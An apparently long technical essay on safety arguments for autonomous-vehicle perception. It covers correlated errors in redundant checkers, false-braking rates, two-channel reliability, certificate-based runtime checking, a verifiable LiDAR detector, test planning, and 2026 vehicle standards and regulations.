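Two checks can fail together even when neither affects the other, because some images are hard for both. Suppose each check wrongly accepts 10% of bad certificates in glare and 0.1% otherwise, and glare affects one image in 11. Each check then has an average error rate of 1%. If their results are independent in any given light, both checks accept 1% of the bad certificates in glare, which makes the joint error rate about 0.09% overall. Multiplying the two average rates would give only 0.01%.

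In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) measured such correlations between pairs of small image classifiers. Two networks trained on the same handwritten letters had an error correlation of 0.71. Giving them different architectures made almost no difference. Training them on separate images reduced the correlation to 0.58, and on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, the same change reduced it from about 0.74 to 0.65. If two checks each wrongly accepted 1% of bad certificates and their errors had a correlation of 0.6, both would accept 0.6% of bad certificates, so the second check would remove less than half of the first one's errors.

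These classifiers were wrong on roughly 9% to 34% of images, and correlations may differ for more accurate networks or for hand-written tests. Training that penalised shared errors reduced the average correlation to zero but made the individual networks worse. In another experiment, networks were given images of three-dimensional digits from different directions, as a stand-in for different sensors. Their errors were less correlated but still not independent.

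If two checks erred independently, a designer could show that together they accept fewer than 1 in 10,000 bad certificates by showing that each accepts fewer than 1 in 100, which takes only about 370 error-free trials per check. But as Gottschalk and colleagues point out, the designer would also have to show that the correlation between the checks' errors is no more than about 0.01. By their formula, that takes about 27,000 paired trials, almost as many as the 30,000 needed to test the two checks together.

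Developers of driving systems have nevertheless relied on independence. Mobileye divides perception into a camera subsystem and a radar and LiDAR subsystem, and describes the chance of missing a critical object as the product of each subsystem's chance of missing it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) makes a weaker assumption. It considers three subsystems that decide by majority, each missing a danger with probability at most $p$, and lets any two fail together up to $c$ times as often as they would if they were independent. The majority then misses a danger with probability at most $3cp^2$. On this basis, about $10^5$ test examples could replace $10^9$.

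The value of $c$ is about $1 + \rho/p$, so for a fixed correlation $\rho$ it grows as the subsystems improve. With $\rho$ at 0.1, $c$ is about 11 when $p$ is 1% and about 10,000 when $p$ is 1 in 100,000. A small $c$ is therefore a much stronger assumption for good subsystems than for poor ones.

Adding evidence with a different physical basis is more promising than adding crops. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a design in which several AI perception models vote, a monitor excludes any that are inconsistent, and a separate path without AI serves as a fallback. For a vehicle certificate, one LiDAR reading from the car ahead would probably add more than a seventh crop, because camera glare does not affect LiDAR.

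### How often the car would brake for nothing

At 10 checks a second, the checker makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If each rejection makes the car brake, a false rejection rate of 1 in 10,000 would cause the car to brake needlessly an average of 3.6 times an hour.

A common remedy is to brake only after several failures in a row. Requiring three failures delays braking until 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 30 metres per second travels 6 metres in that time. The delay also occurs when the danger is real, so the checker has to add this distance to the stopping distance.

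Successive results are not independent, because a wheel hidden in one frame is usually still hidden a tenth of a second later. If they were independent, three false rejections in a row would occur about once in 28 million hours. If instead each false rejection has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the same 3.6 rejections an hour come in runs. A new run starts about once every 2.8 hours, and 81% of runs last at least three frames, so the car would still brake needlessly about once every 3.4 hours. The three-frame rule removes brief errors caused by sensor noise, but it does little about errors caused by a faded number plate or a vehicle with no stored shape.

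Unnecessary braking is itself dangerous. Suppose two cars travel at 30 metres per second, 30 metres apart, and the front one brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The driver behind starts braking equally hard 1.5 seconds later, when the front car is 12 metres per second slower and the gap has shrunk to 21 metres. The cars collide after another 1.75 seconds, with the speed difference still 12 metres per second (43 km/h). If the front car had braked at only 3 metres per second squared and the driver behind had responded in the same way, the gap would have shrunk by less than 6 metres.

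This suggests a graded response, in which the checker triggers gentle braking at the first failure and full braking at the third. Gentle braking alone would not be safe, because a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 150 metres to stop when braking at 3 metres per second squared, but only 56 metres under full braking.

*Failing to Learn* (2017) observes that test drivers notice false detections more readily than missed objects, because the car stops or swerves for something that isn't there. This could lead developers to loosen the checker whenever drivers complain, while its false acceptances go unnoticed.

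A checker makes the car safer only if it prevents more harm than its needless interventions cause. Suppose the controller makes one claim every 10,000 hours that would cause a crash, and the checker catches every such claim. At 3.6 needless interventions an hour, the checker would also brake 36,000 times without reason in those 10,000 hours. If more than one of those interventions caused an equally serious crash, the car would be safer without the checker.

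### Pairing the controller with a checker that may be perfect

Multiplying two failure rates is valid in one special case. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) studies systems with two channels, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. Channel A is complex and certain to contain faults, while channel B is so simple that it may contain none. The idea came from the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where a software system of about 100,000 lines and a much simpler hard-wired system can each shut down the reactor.

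Let $p_A$ be the probability that A fails when the system needs it, and $p_B$ the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is some situation in which it would fail. Then

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le p_A \times p_B.$$

The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the worst-case assumption that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. They can then multiply the probability that A fails, $p_A$, by the probability that B is imperfect, $p_B$. Once these probabilities are known, A's failure in a particular situation gives no further information about whether B contains a fault, because that was settled when engineers built B. If both channels are known to be fallible, their failure probabilities can't safely be multiplied, because a hard situation can make both fail.

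In practice, nobody knows $p_A$ and $p_B$ exactly, and doubts about one channel can raise doubts about the other. For example, if A fails in testing because engineers misunderstood the requirements, B may have the same flaw. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability $C$ for causes common to both channels, which gives approximately $C + p_A p_B$. In their example, $C$ is $10^{-5}$, $p_A$ is $10^{-3}$ and $p_B$ is $10^{-2}$, so the total is $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Improving either channel could at best halve this figure. In the UK, assessors commonly refuse to accept a claimed failure probability below about $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$ for a whole system, however good its parts.

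The main controller and the checker resemble channels A and B, but the result does not carry over directly. Perfection here means never failing in operation, not just meeting a specification. A checker that tests image crops is known to be imperfect, because a half-size picture of a car in the right position would pass. $p_B$ is therefore 1, and the formula gives the checker no credit.

A modified version separates faults in the code from evidence that misleads correct code. Let $p_B$ be the probability that the checker's code departs from its specification, and let $q$ be the probability that correct code accepts the certificate, given that the controller's claim is dangerously wrong. By the same reasoning,

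$$P(\text{dangerous claim accepted}) \le p_A\,(p_B + q).$$

If the controller makes a dangerous claim in 1 of 1,000 encounters with other vehicles, and $p_B$ and $q$ are both 1%, the limit is 1 accepted dangerous claim in 50,000 encounters. Formal verification can reduce $p_B$ but leaves $q$ unchanged. Since $q$ counts only cases in which the controller is wrong, it includes any tendency of the two to fail together. Measuring $q$ therefore requires tests on wrong claims of the kind the controller really makes.

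A flawed specification can make $q$ very large for a particular hazard. If the specification does not mention trailers, a perfectly coded checker will accept the distance to the towing car every time. Littlewood and Rushby illustrate the problem with an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in February 2005. Other tanks still held fuel, but the computer that controlled fuel transfer could not get its commands to the pumps. The warning computer was designed to ignore the alarm from a separate fuel-level monitor unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to prevent false alarms, and conclude that a monitor should test the conditions that keep the whole system safe, such as enough fuel in each tank, rather than the detailed requirements of a component. For a car, the corresponding condition is that it can stop before it reaches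 the nearest surface in its path.

Writing the argument in formal logic can expose some gaps of this kind. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) does this for a pedestrian detector whose boxes are enlarged until they cover every labelled pedestrian in the training data. The first argument had two premises, that the enlarged boxes cover the labels and that the training data represent the road. Cheng and colleagues worked through the deduction with an interactive theorem prover, in which a person guides the proof and the software checks each step. The conclusion did not follow until they added that the labels themselves cover the pedestrians, along with a basic rule about one area covering another. If both original premises had 100% confidence, common methods of combining confidence scores would have given the conclusion 100%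 as well, so the paper treats such scores as upper limits. The proof attempt exposed a missing step between stated premises, but it would not have revealed that nobody had thought of trailers.

### A test plan

The tests have to measure false acceptance and false rejection separately, because they need different certificates. This plan is a design suggestion.

| Test set | How to obtain it | What it measures |
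|---|---|---|
| Recorded failures | Certificates from drives on which the controller reported a wrong distance or a nonexistent vehicle | False acceptance of errors that really occur |
| Deliberately wrong certificates | Correct certificates with the distance, model or part names changed | The smallest error that the checker reliably catches |
| Rare vehicles | Trailers, articulated buses, towed cars, modified pickups | Both kinds of error where stored shapes are least reliable |
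| Bad weather and low sun | Repeated drives on the same roads in different conditions | Both kinds of error, and how often several checks fail together |
| Ordinary driving | Long unselected recordings | False rejections an hour, and how long runs of them last |

The designer should report results for deliberately wrong certificates separately for each size of error. The checker may accept most claims that overstate the distance by 3% and almost none that double it, so a single average would depend mainly on how many errors of each size the test includes.

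If the checker accepts none of $n$ independent wrong certificates, the test limits its false acceptance rate to about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for miles driven without a death. This means that a checker with a higher rate would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that it does not mean a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit. A limit of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 trials if there are no false acceptances, and about 47,000 if there is one.

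The same paper also describes a way to take earlier evidence into account. By its main theorem, an assessor who is already 80% sure that the error rate is below 1 in 100,000 needs only about 17,000 error-free trials to become 95% sure that it is below 1 in 10,000. This reduction in trials depends entirely on the assessor's initial 80% confidence. Verifying the code is not enough to justify that confidence, because misleading image evidence can still cause the checker to make errors.

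Trials have to be independent, but video frames are not. At 10 frames a second, a car records 30,000 frames in 50 minutes, perhaps of only 25 different vehicles. Gottschalk and colleagues assume for their estimates that frames are nearly independent once the car has moved 10 metres, but a car can follow the same lorry for many kilometres. It is safer to count each encounter with a vehicle as one trial. At one new vehicle every two minutes, 30,000 encounters take 1,000 hours of driving. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) mention a belief that dependence between successive trials has a negligible effect when failures are rare, but they ask for further studies. Relying on this belief for consecutive images of one car would be unwise.

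The checks can also perform poorly in some cases despite a good overall result. If 5% of the 30,000 trials are in heavy rain, those 1,500 trials can establish only that the false acceptance rate in rain is below about 1 in 500. If 60 trials involve articulated buses, the upper limit for buses is 5%. Recorded failures are the best evidence about $q$, but they are probably even scarcer than trials in heavy rain or with articulated buses.

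The designer needs separate data for tuning and testing the checker. Tuning includes choosing the reprojection tolerance, the thresholds for the crop tests and the number of passes required. The designer splits the recordings by journey and vehicle so that near-identical frames cannot end up in both sets. If the checker fails a test and the designer adjusts it, the recordings from that test become tuning data, and the next test needs new ones.

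Errors in the reference distances must be smaller than the errors under test. A designer cannot use LiDAR and camera recordings that disagree by 3 metres to test whether the checker catches a 2-metre error. The tests also need a definition of failure. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) asks whether a sensor that identifies an object in 59 of 60 frames has failed, and argues that an error with no effect on safe driving should not count. That is reasonable for a whole car, but applying it to the checker would let a designer dismiss a false acceptance because the road happened to be clear. The tests should count every accepted claim whose error exceeds the stated limit as a failure, whether or not a crash would have followed.

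Retraining the detector makes some of these results out of date even if the checker stays the same. Zhao, Salako and colleagues point out that changing the learned part of a system changes which failures its safety subsystem has to handle. A retrained detector may make fewer mistakes overall, but the checker could accept a larger share of them. The proof of the checker's code would still hold, but $q$ and the false rejection rate would have to be measured again.

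## Arguing safety from partial evidence

An error rate for the checker supports a safety case only if an argument connects that rate to a hazard. For a car following another along a motorway lane, the hazard is a collision with whatever is in front. The certificate contains crops of the lead car's lamps and number plate, the ID number of a stored shape model and a claimed pose. We found no published safety case for such a certificate, so we construct the argument here from the checks described so far.

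### The top claim

Ramakrishna, Hartsell and colleagues (2020), in *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation*, worked on nearly the same situation, with two remote-controlled cars on an indoor track. Their top claim has two halves joined by "and": the rear car has detected the one in front, and the distance between them is above a safe minimum. (The printed formula has the inequality backwards, so it would require the distance to be below the minimum.)

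The "and" makes the claim false on an empty road, where there is no car to detect. Changing it to "if the software has detected a car, the distance is above the minimum" solves that problem but creates a worse one, because the claim is then true whenever the detector misses the car. The top claim therefore has to be about the vehicles on the road, detected or not:

*In the stated conditions, whenever the checker approves a speed, the car can stop before it reaches the nearest vehicle in its lane.*

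The safety argument depends heavily on the stated conditions. Ramakrishna and colleagues attached conditions to each piece of evidence. For example, their camera worked best in even light of 800 to 1,000 lumens, and their LiDAR was reliable in small rooms because its range was 12 metres. For the motorway, the conditions might be a dry road, daylight, a speed of at most 20 metres per second, little change of slope, and a lead car with a stored shape and no trailer. The car can measure its own speed, but it cannot easily confirm that the lead car has no trailer, so that condition is an assumption.

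### Steps settled in advance and steps settled on the road

| Step | When settled | Main assumption | Observation that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The car can stop within the calculated distance | Design time | It brakes at 5 metres per second squared or harder after at most half a second | A longer test stop on a permitted road |
| 2. Camera frames are genuine, current and correctly calibrated | Design time, with regular rechecks | The camera has not moved and the clocks agree | A target at a known position appears at the wrong pixel |
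| 3. The checker's code meets its specification | Design time | The proof covers the code that runs in the car | The code accepts a certificate that the specification rejects |
| 4. If a certificate meets the specification, the vehicle is at least a calculated distance away | Design time | The stored shape is right, the crops show the named parts and nothing sticks out behind the car | An accepted certificate for a vehicle that is nearer |
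| 5. This certificate meets the specification | On the road, in every cycle | Steps 2 and 3 hold | A failed check, after which the car brakes |
| 6. Nothing in the lane is nearer than this vehicle | Never | The detector has missed nothing | Any nearer object, such as a motorcycle |

Steps 1 to 5 support a claim about one vehicle. The top claim also needs step 6, and nothing in the certificate supports it.

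Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and the lead car might stop dead, so the car needs a gap of 50 metres. The controller claims that the lead car's lamps are 60 metres away. With a focal length of 1,200 pixels, lamps 1.4 metres apart should then appear 14 pixels either side of the lead car's centreline. If the checker allows 2 pixels for all image errors, the true offset could be 16 pixels, which would put the lamps 52.5 metres away. The frame is 0.2 seconds old, so the gap may have shrunk by 4 metres, and the bumper may extend 0.3 metres behind the lamps. Only 48.2 metres are certain, so the checker does not approve the speed. A claim of 65 metres would leave 52.0 metres and pass.

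Engineers must choose and justify the 2 pixels, the 0.3 metres and the formula at design time. The certificate supplies the frame, the parts, the pose and the claimed distance. The measured false acceptance rate also belongs in step 4, because a crop can pass its test without showing a lamp. Ramakrishna and colleagues describe a proposal by Hawkins and others to write two linked arguments, one for safety and one for how much confidence the evidence deserves. The false acceptance rate would go in the confidence argument.

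### A gap between two proofs

Steps 3 and 4 need separate arguments because correct code can still enforce a flawed specification. Jackson and colleagues also separate the two for their LiDAR certificate. They prove that the code meets its specification and argue separately that meeting the specification is enough for safety on the road.

The published specification has a gap that is not apparent from either part. The certificate contains a list of row heights and a separate list of the rows of LiDAR readings, but the specification doesn't require the two lists to have the same length. The checker confirms that the highest stated height reaches the top of the lane's cross-section and the lowest reaches the bottom, then tests the readings row by row. If the controller sends two heights that span the cross-section and an empty list of rows, there are no readings to fail the remaining tests,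 and the checker accepts a certificate that contains no evidence.

The group presumably intended one height for each row, which one more line of code would enforce. The proof of the code is still valid because the code and the specification both omit this requirement. The gap seems to have come from the group's decision to have the controller state the row heights, which made verification "nearly trivial" but also allowed heights without readings.

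A vehicle certificate could easily have the same fault. If the checker tests every crop it receives but never counts them, a certificate with no crops passes. Moving work to the controller is still a good idea if the specification requires the checker to confirm everything the controller now reports.

### What the argument gains from the certificate

With steps 1 to 5 in place, the safety case can claim that a certain kind of vehicle, in certain conditions, is at least a calculated distance away. This claim is narrow, but it is about the road rather than the detector's average performance, and engineers can look for counterexamples.

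The certificate also exposes detections that the image doesn't support. If the detector mistakes a patch of shadow for a lead car 65 metres away, the controller has to find lamps and a number plate in the shadow, and the certificate is refused if it can't. The immediate benefit may be small, since a cautiously designed car would slow down for the false detection anyway. The larger benefit is that each refusal leaves a record of the frame, the claim and the failed test, which developers can use to find faults before they cause a crash.

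Finally, the certificate removes the detector from the trusted base only for the claim about the reported vehicle, so the detector remains in the trusted base for step 6. A safety case that lists the detector as untrusted would be misleading if it did not state which claim this applies to.

Jackson and colleagues contrast certificates that establish safety from end to end with sanity checks, which test a few things that ought to be true. A controller can pass many sanity checks and still fail. By that standard, the lamp-and-plate certificate on its own is closer to a good sanity check, because the car can hit something even when every test gives the right answer.

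### Objects the detector never reported

Suppose the lead car is 65 metres away and the detector has missed a stationary motorcycle 30 metres away. The motorcycle is 0.8 metres wide and stands 1 metre to the right of the lane's centre. In the image, it extends from 24 to 56 pixels to the right of centre, while the lead car's right lamp is 13 pixels to the right. The motorcycle does not cover any of the crops, so the checker approves the speed and the car hits the motorcycle.

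More parts or stricter tests would not help, because all the evidence in the certificate is correct. The formal argument by Cheng and colleagues for a pedestrian detector has the same limit, because enlarging each box until it covers the pedestrian helps only if the detector has drawn a box.

A second certificate, such as the group's LiDAR certificate, could support step 6 by showing that nothing is in the way. In the example, it would have to cover the lane out to 50 metres. Suppose the maximum spacing between readings is 0.9 metres at that distance. The checker scales nearer readings up to the 50-metre plane, where a motorcycle 0.8 metres wide and 30 metres away becomes $0.8 \times 50/30 = 1.33$ metres wide. This is wider than the spacing, so at least one reading must fall on the motorcycle if it is also tall enough. The certificate would then fail either the distance test or the density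 test.

The guarantee covers this motorcycle out to 44 metres. Between 44 and 50 metres, its scaled width is less than 0.9 metres, so it could fit between two readings. Extending the guarantee to 50 metres requires a spacing below 0.8 metres.

The second certificate also depends on knowing where the lane is, which Jackson and colleagues treat as a separate problem. If the lane estimate were 1 metre too far to the left, most of the motorcycle would be outside the tested area. The argument would therefore need a third certificate, for the lane lines. With all three, step 6 becomes "nothing above a stated size is nearer", which evidence can support.

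On a car with only cameras, the equivalent would be crops of bare road covering the lane. For a camera 1.4 metres above the road, a 3.6-metre-wide lane fills about 55,000 pixels between 8 and 50 metres away, or 2.7% of a 1,920 by 1,080 frame. The controller could easily send them all. However, only about 4,400 of these pixels show the far half of the stopping distance, from 25 to 50 metres, so the crops provide the least evidence where the car most needs an early warning.

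The checker would also have to decide whether each image crop shows road. If it accepted only surfaces that looked like the nearby asphalt, the car would brake for shadows, puddles and repairs, while a grey object in poor light might pass. The crops would also miss a ladder sticking out from a van at roof height, because it would hide none of the road being checked. We found no published camera certificate of this kind. A second certificate therefore closes much of the gap when the car has LiDAR, but for cameras alone it is still an idea with a serious unsolved problem.

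### A LiDAR detector with a provable limit

The alternative is to give up on evidence from the controller and run a separate obstacle detector simple enough to analyse. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach with Depth Clustering, an existing program with no neural network. The program processes a scan of 169,600 points in 40 milliseconds on one core of a small embedded computer.

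The program first separates road from obstacles. A LiDAR scanner sends out beams at fixed angles, one above another. For each vertical column of readings, the program starts with the lowest, which it treats as road, and calculates the slope of the line from each reading to the next. On a flat road the slope is near zero. If the slope changes by more than a threshold, which Bansal and colleagues set at 10°, the program classifies that reading and those above it as an obstacle.

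They then proved when this must succeed. For an upright obstacle on flat ground, with no sensor noise, the program detects it if and only if one of these conditions holds:

- at least two beams hit it;
- one beam hits it, and the line from the last reading on the road to that point is steeper than the threshold.

The first condition is enough because two readings on a vertical face have a slope of 90° between them. Let $\alpha$ be the slope from the road to the lower reading. The slope changes by $\alpha$ and then by $90° - \alpha$. These two changes add up to 90°, so at least one is 45° or more, well above the threshold.

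The second condition depends on where the beams fall. Suppose the scanner is 2.184 metres above the road, as on the cars that supplied the test data, and two neighbouring beams are 0.4° apart. The lower beam hits the road at 20 metres. If a low obstacle is at 20.2 metres, the upper beam hits it 12 centimetres up and the slope is 31°, which is steep enough for the program to detect the obstacle from that beam alone. If the obstacle is at 21 metres, the upper beam hits it 4 centimetres up and the slope is 2°. The program then misses the obstacle unless it is tall enough for a third, higher beam to hit it too.

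Bansal and colleagues extended the analysis to leaning obstacles, obstacles with a gap underneath, sloping roads and noisy readings. In the main cases they plotted, including a leaning surface and a car body 27 centimetres off the ground, the minimum detectable height was below half a metre throughout the sensor's 75-metre range. An obstacle also has to be wide enough for a beam to hit it, about 18 centimetres at 75 metres.

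A guarantee in this form is useful to a safety case because engineers can convert it into a speed limit, which no one can derive from the weights of a neural detector. For example, a car travelling at 25 metres per second can stop within 75 metres if it starts braking after half a second and slows at 5 metres per second squared. This calculation makes no allowance for errors in the distance.

Like the LiDAR certificate, the guarantee requires every beam that hits something solid to produce a return, so it does not hold in fog or rain. It also requires at least one reading from the road in front of the obstacle, so the main scanner cannot cover the nearest 6.7 metres.

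Bansal and colleagues tested the program on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public data set. A detection counted only if it overestimated the distance by no more than 10 centimetres plus 5% and covered at least 75% of the obstacle's near side.

| Stage | Obstacles |
|---|---|
| Labelled in the 16 scenes | 98,224 |
| At least 6.7 metres away | 93,030 |
| Close enough to pose a risk of collision | 7,565 |
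| Detected, by the automatic test | 7,402 |
| Apparent misses | 163 |

The researchers then inspected the 163 apparent misses by eye and concluded that none was a real miss. They attributed 153 to labels that were larger than the real object or offset from it, and 10 to a single vehicle that the program had split in two over consecutive frames.

Zero misses in 7,565 is a good test result, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds, and it supports the safety case less well than the proof does. The researchers reclassified every failure of their own method by hand, and they counted the same vehicle again in each frame. If the 16 scenes are the independent trials, finding no misses shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one scene in six contains a miss.

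This detector directly tests Jackson and colleagues' argument that a monitor with its own simple perception cannot be verifiable, sensitive and tolerant at once. It appears to be verifiable and, in clear weather, sensitive. Bansal and colleagues did not report how often it detects obstacles that are not there, so its tolerance is unknown. They also left the car's response to a missed obstacle for later work. Snow would violate their assumptions. With a certificate, by contrast, the complex controller can filter out the snow, but the certificate must still account for the whole lane.

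### Separate channels and miles driven

Mobileye addresses the same hazard with several complex systems instead of one simple one. In its primary, guardian and fallback design, the primary system produces an answer and the guardian checks whether it is acceptable. If the guardian rejects the answer, the fallback supplies another.

The combination fails only when two of the three systems fail together. If the primary system is wrong, the combination fails when the guardian accepts the wrong answer, or rejects it and the fallback is also wrong. A correct primary answer is lost only if the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong. Certified control fits the same description, with the checker as the guardian and braking as the fallback. But Mobileye's guardian may be a learned system that produces no evidence for its decisions, so the safety case depends on how often the systems fail together.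 The measurements of paired networks showed that this rate is hard to establish.

Statistical testing needs no argument about how the software works. Jackson and colleagues regard this independence from the design as its greatest strength and also its greatest weakness, since testers cannot use knowledge of the design to concentrate on its weakest points. The required distance is shorter for collisions with a vehicle in front than for deaths of every kind. Three million miles without such a collision would support a rate below one per million miles. This evidence also covers trailers, motorcycles and anything else the engineers forgot, which no argument from the design can do. But it applies only to the software version and roads tested.

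The table applies each approach to the missed motorcycle.

| Approach | Would it prevent the collision? | What the safety case must trust | Main open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp-and-plate certificate | No, unless the motorcycle hides a crop | Camera, checker, stored shapes, and the detector for anything unreported | How to show the rest of the lane is clear |
| The same with LiDAR and lane certificates | Yes, in the example | Camera, LiDAR, checker | Bad weather, and thin or low objects |
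| Verifiable LiDAR detector | Yes in clear weather, if the car responds correctly | LiDAR, the detector's code, the braking logic | False alarms |
| Primary, guardian and fallback | Yes, if at least two of the three are right | That the systems rarely fail together | How to measure joint failures |
| Statistical testing alone | No, but enough testing would show how often it happens | That future roads and software resemble those tested | What each software update changes |

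These approaches can be combined. A car with LiDAR could use the verifiable detector in clear weather and certificates when it has to filter out snow. Developers would still need test miles to find what both methods miss.

### What the standards require

Four standards each cover part of this argument. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, and requires a safety case. It applies most directly to the brakes, the checker's code and the computer that runs it. It also allows designers to assign a strict safety requirement to one component and no special rating to another, provided the two are sufficiently independent. A verified checker paired with an unverified controller fits this pattern well.

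ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault in the system. For example, a detector may miss a motorcycle because its training data included none like it, or a checker may accept a car with a trailer, even though both are working as built. Steps 4 and 6 fall under this standard. Cheng and colleagues criticised the 2019 edition for offering only a high-level method and leaving engineers to interpret how to build the evidence. A full standard replaced that edition in 2022.

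ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It requires an argument that the learned components are safe enough, including evidence about their training data. UL 4600 applies to autonomous products as a whole. It requires a safety case and lists many topics the case must address, but lets the manufacturer choose the technology.

We found no provision in these standards for one program to send another evidence justifying each action. A certificate would have to be included in the safety case as an ordinary design measure, with its own hazards and tests.

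### UN, EU and US rules in late 2026

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. According to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald, the forum voted separately on identical rules under two international agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one participating country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada voted only under the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition.

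The regulation under the 1958 agreement is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect when that period ends in late January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the 62 parties, meaning at least 13, object. That seems unlikely because the vote was unanimous.

The draft rules centre on a safety case. According to the law firm Sidley's account, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the case must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must support it with simulation, track tests and road tests, and authorities can demand more. Manufacturers must also define the roads, weather and traffic in which the system may operate, so the conditions stated in a top claim carry legal weight.

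The draft sets no numerical performance limits and mandates no technology. Its general requirements include a broader form of step 6, that the system detect and respond to the objects relevant to driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the version for the 1998 agreement, adds that the safety case must cover the entire driving task. A certificate for the lead car could therefore support only one branch of that case.

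The published summaries do not mention certificates, image crops or any other evidence checked while the vehicle is moving. Such certificates could still be useful, because manufacturers have to report safety-relevant events after the vehicles go on sale, and the vehicles have to store data about how the system performed. A refused certificate is a compact record of both the event and the reason for it. A draft guidance document on the evidence manufacturers should supply, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), may give more detail. Its drafters planned to submit a revised version in September 2026.

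The European Union's rules for approving automated driving systems require what is in substance a safety case. The European Commission explains in their preamble that the manufacturer must provide documentation showing that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026, partly to add a separate annex for automated valet parking. The available provisions do not mention evidence of this kind either.

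The United States had no comparable federal regulation when Sidley wrote in March 2026. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the UN rules do not automatically change US law. Sidley considered it almost certain that the United States would not copy the UN text into its own regulations. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would clarify and expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace differing state rules with a federal framework.

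### Driving networks with no claim to certify

The argument assumes that the controller can output a detection such as "car, 65 metres ahead", which an end-to-end driving network need not do. Tesla has described its driver-assistance software as end-to-end since version 12, released in 2024, and the British company Wayve also builds end-to-end systems. Mobileye instead uses separate subsystems whose outputs engineers can inspect and compare. Some developers combine the approaches by training one network end to end while also making it output objects and lanes.

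Certified control requires designers to be able to explain why their system works. Jackson and colleagues count this requirement among the essential limits of the approach, but they consider it reasonable and say few people would have disputed it before the recent advances in machine learning. They add that an end-to-end network may behave unpredictably in situations missing from its training data, or under deliberate attack. They argue similarly for LiDAR that a designer with a sound argument for a way of detecting obstacles should be able to turn that argument into a certificate, and that the method itself becomes doubtful if this is not possible.

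A neural detector can detect nearly every car correctly even if no one can identify the pixels that prove a car is there. The lack of a certificate makes the detector's reliability harder to demonstrate, but it is not evidence that the detector is unreliable. An end-to-end network with an excellent record over hundreds of millions of miles might well be safer than a certified car that brakes because a number plate is faded.

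The limitation is also less fundamental than the 2021 paper suggests, because a certificate has to show that an action is safe, not how the controller chose it. An end-to-end network could propose the speed while a separate perception program looked for the lead car's lamps and plate and assembled the evidence. The checker would work the same way whether one program or two were involved, and both programs would stay outside the trusted base for the claims the certificates support. This design would require a second perception system and cause more needless braking, since the car would slow down whenever the network proposed a safe speed but the other program could not find the evidence.

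The UN rules do not settle this dispute. They require manufacturers to justify the system as a whole, as Jackson and colleagues wanted, but not each action it takes on the road. The developer of an end-to-end network can try to meet these rules with simulations, track tests and driving records.
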